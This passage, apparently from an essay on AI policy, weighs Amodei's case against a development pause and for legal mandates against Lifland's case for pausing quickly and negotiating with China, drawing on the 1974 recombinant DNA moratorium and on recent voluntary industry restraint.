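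The same reasoning applies to countries. FLI argued in 2023 that a six-month pause was too short for anyone to catch up. Amodei now says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a six-month pause could use up half of it or more. Partly for this reason, he considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

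Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He thinks that learning to build superintelligent AI safely will take many years, and that no country can wait that long without an agreement with its rivals. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind. The disagreement is largely about how hard the safety problem is. If a year or two of extra work would solve most of it, as Amodei hopes, a modest slowdown by American companies might be enough.

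The 1974 moratorium gives Lifland's plan some support. American scientists had no authority abroad, but the French research agency imposed similar terms on its grants that summer. However, France was not racing the United States for military or economic dominance. The Soviet Union was, and it took part in the 1975 conference while running a secret weapons programme.

For companies, the record supports Amodei's conclusion that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The voluntary approach has had a fair trial. The companies ignored a specific request in 2023, and in 2026 the most willing of them managed six weeks of restraint on one model. Amodei's conclusion is also convenient for a chief executive, since it moves the responsibility to Congress, and Dobie is right to be impatient with people who call their own work dangerous and carry on. Eleven weeks after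 Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.
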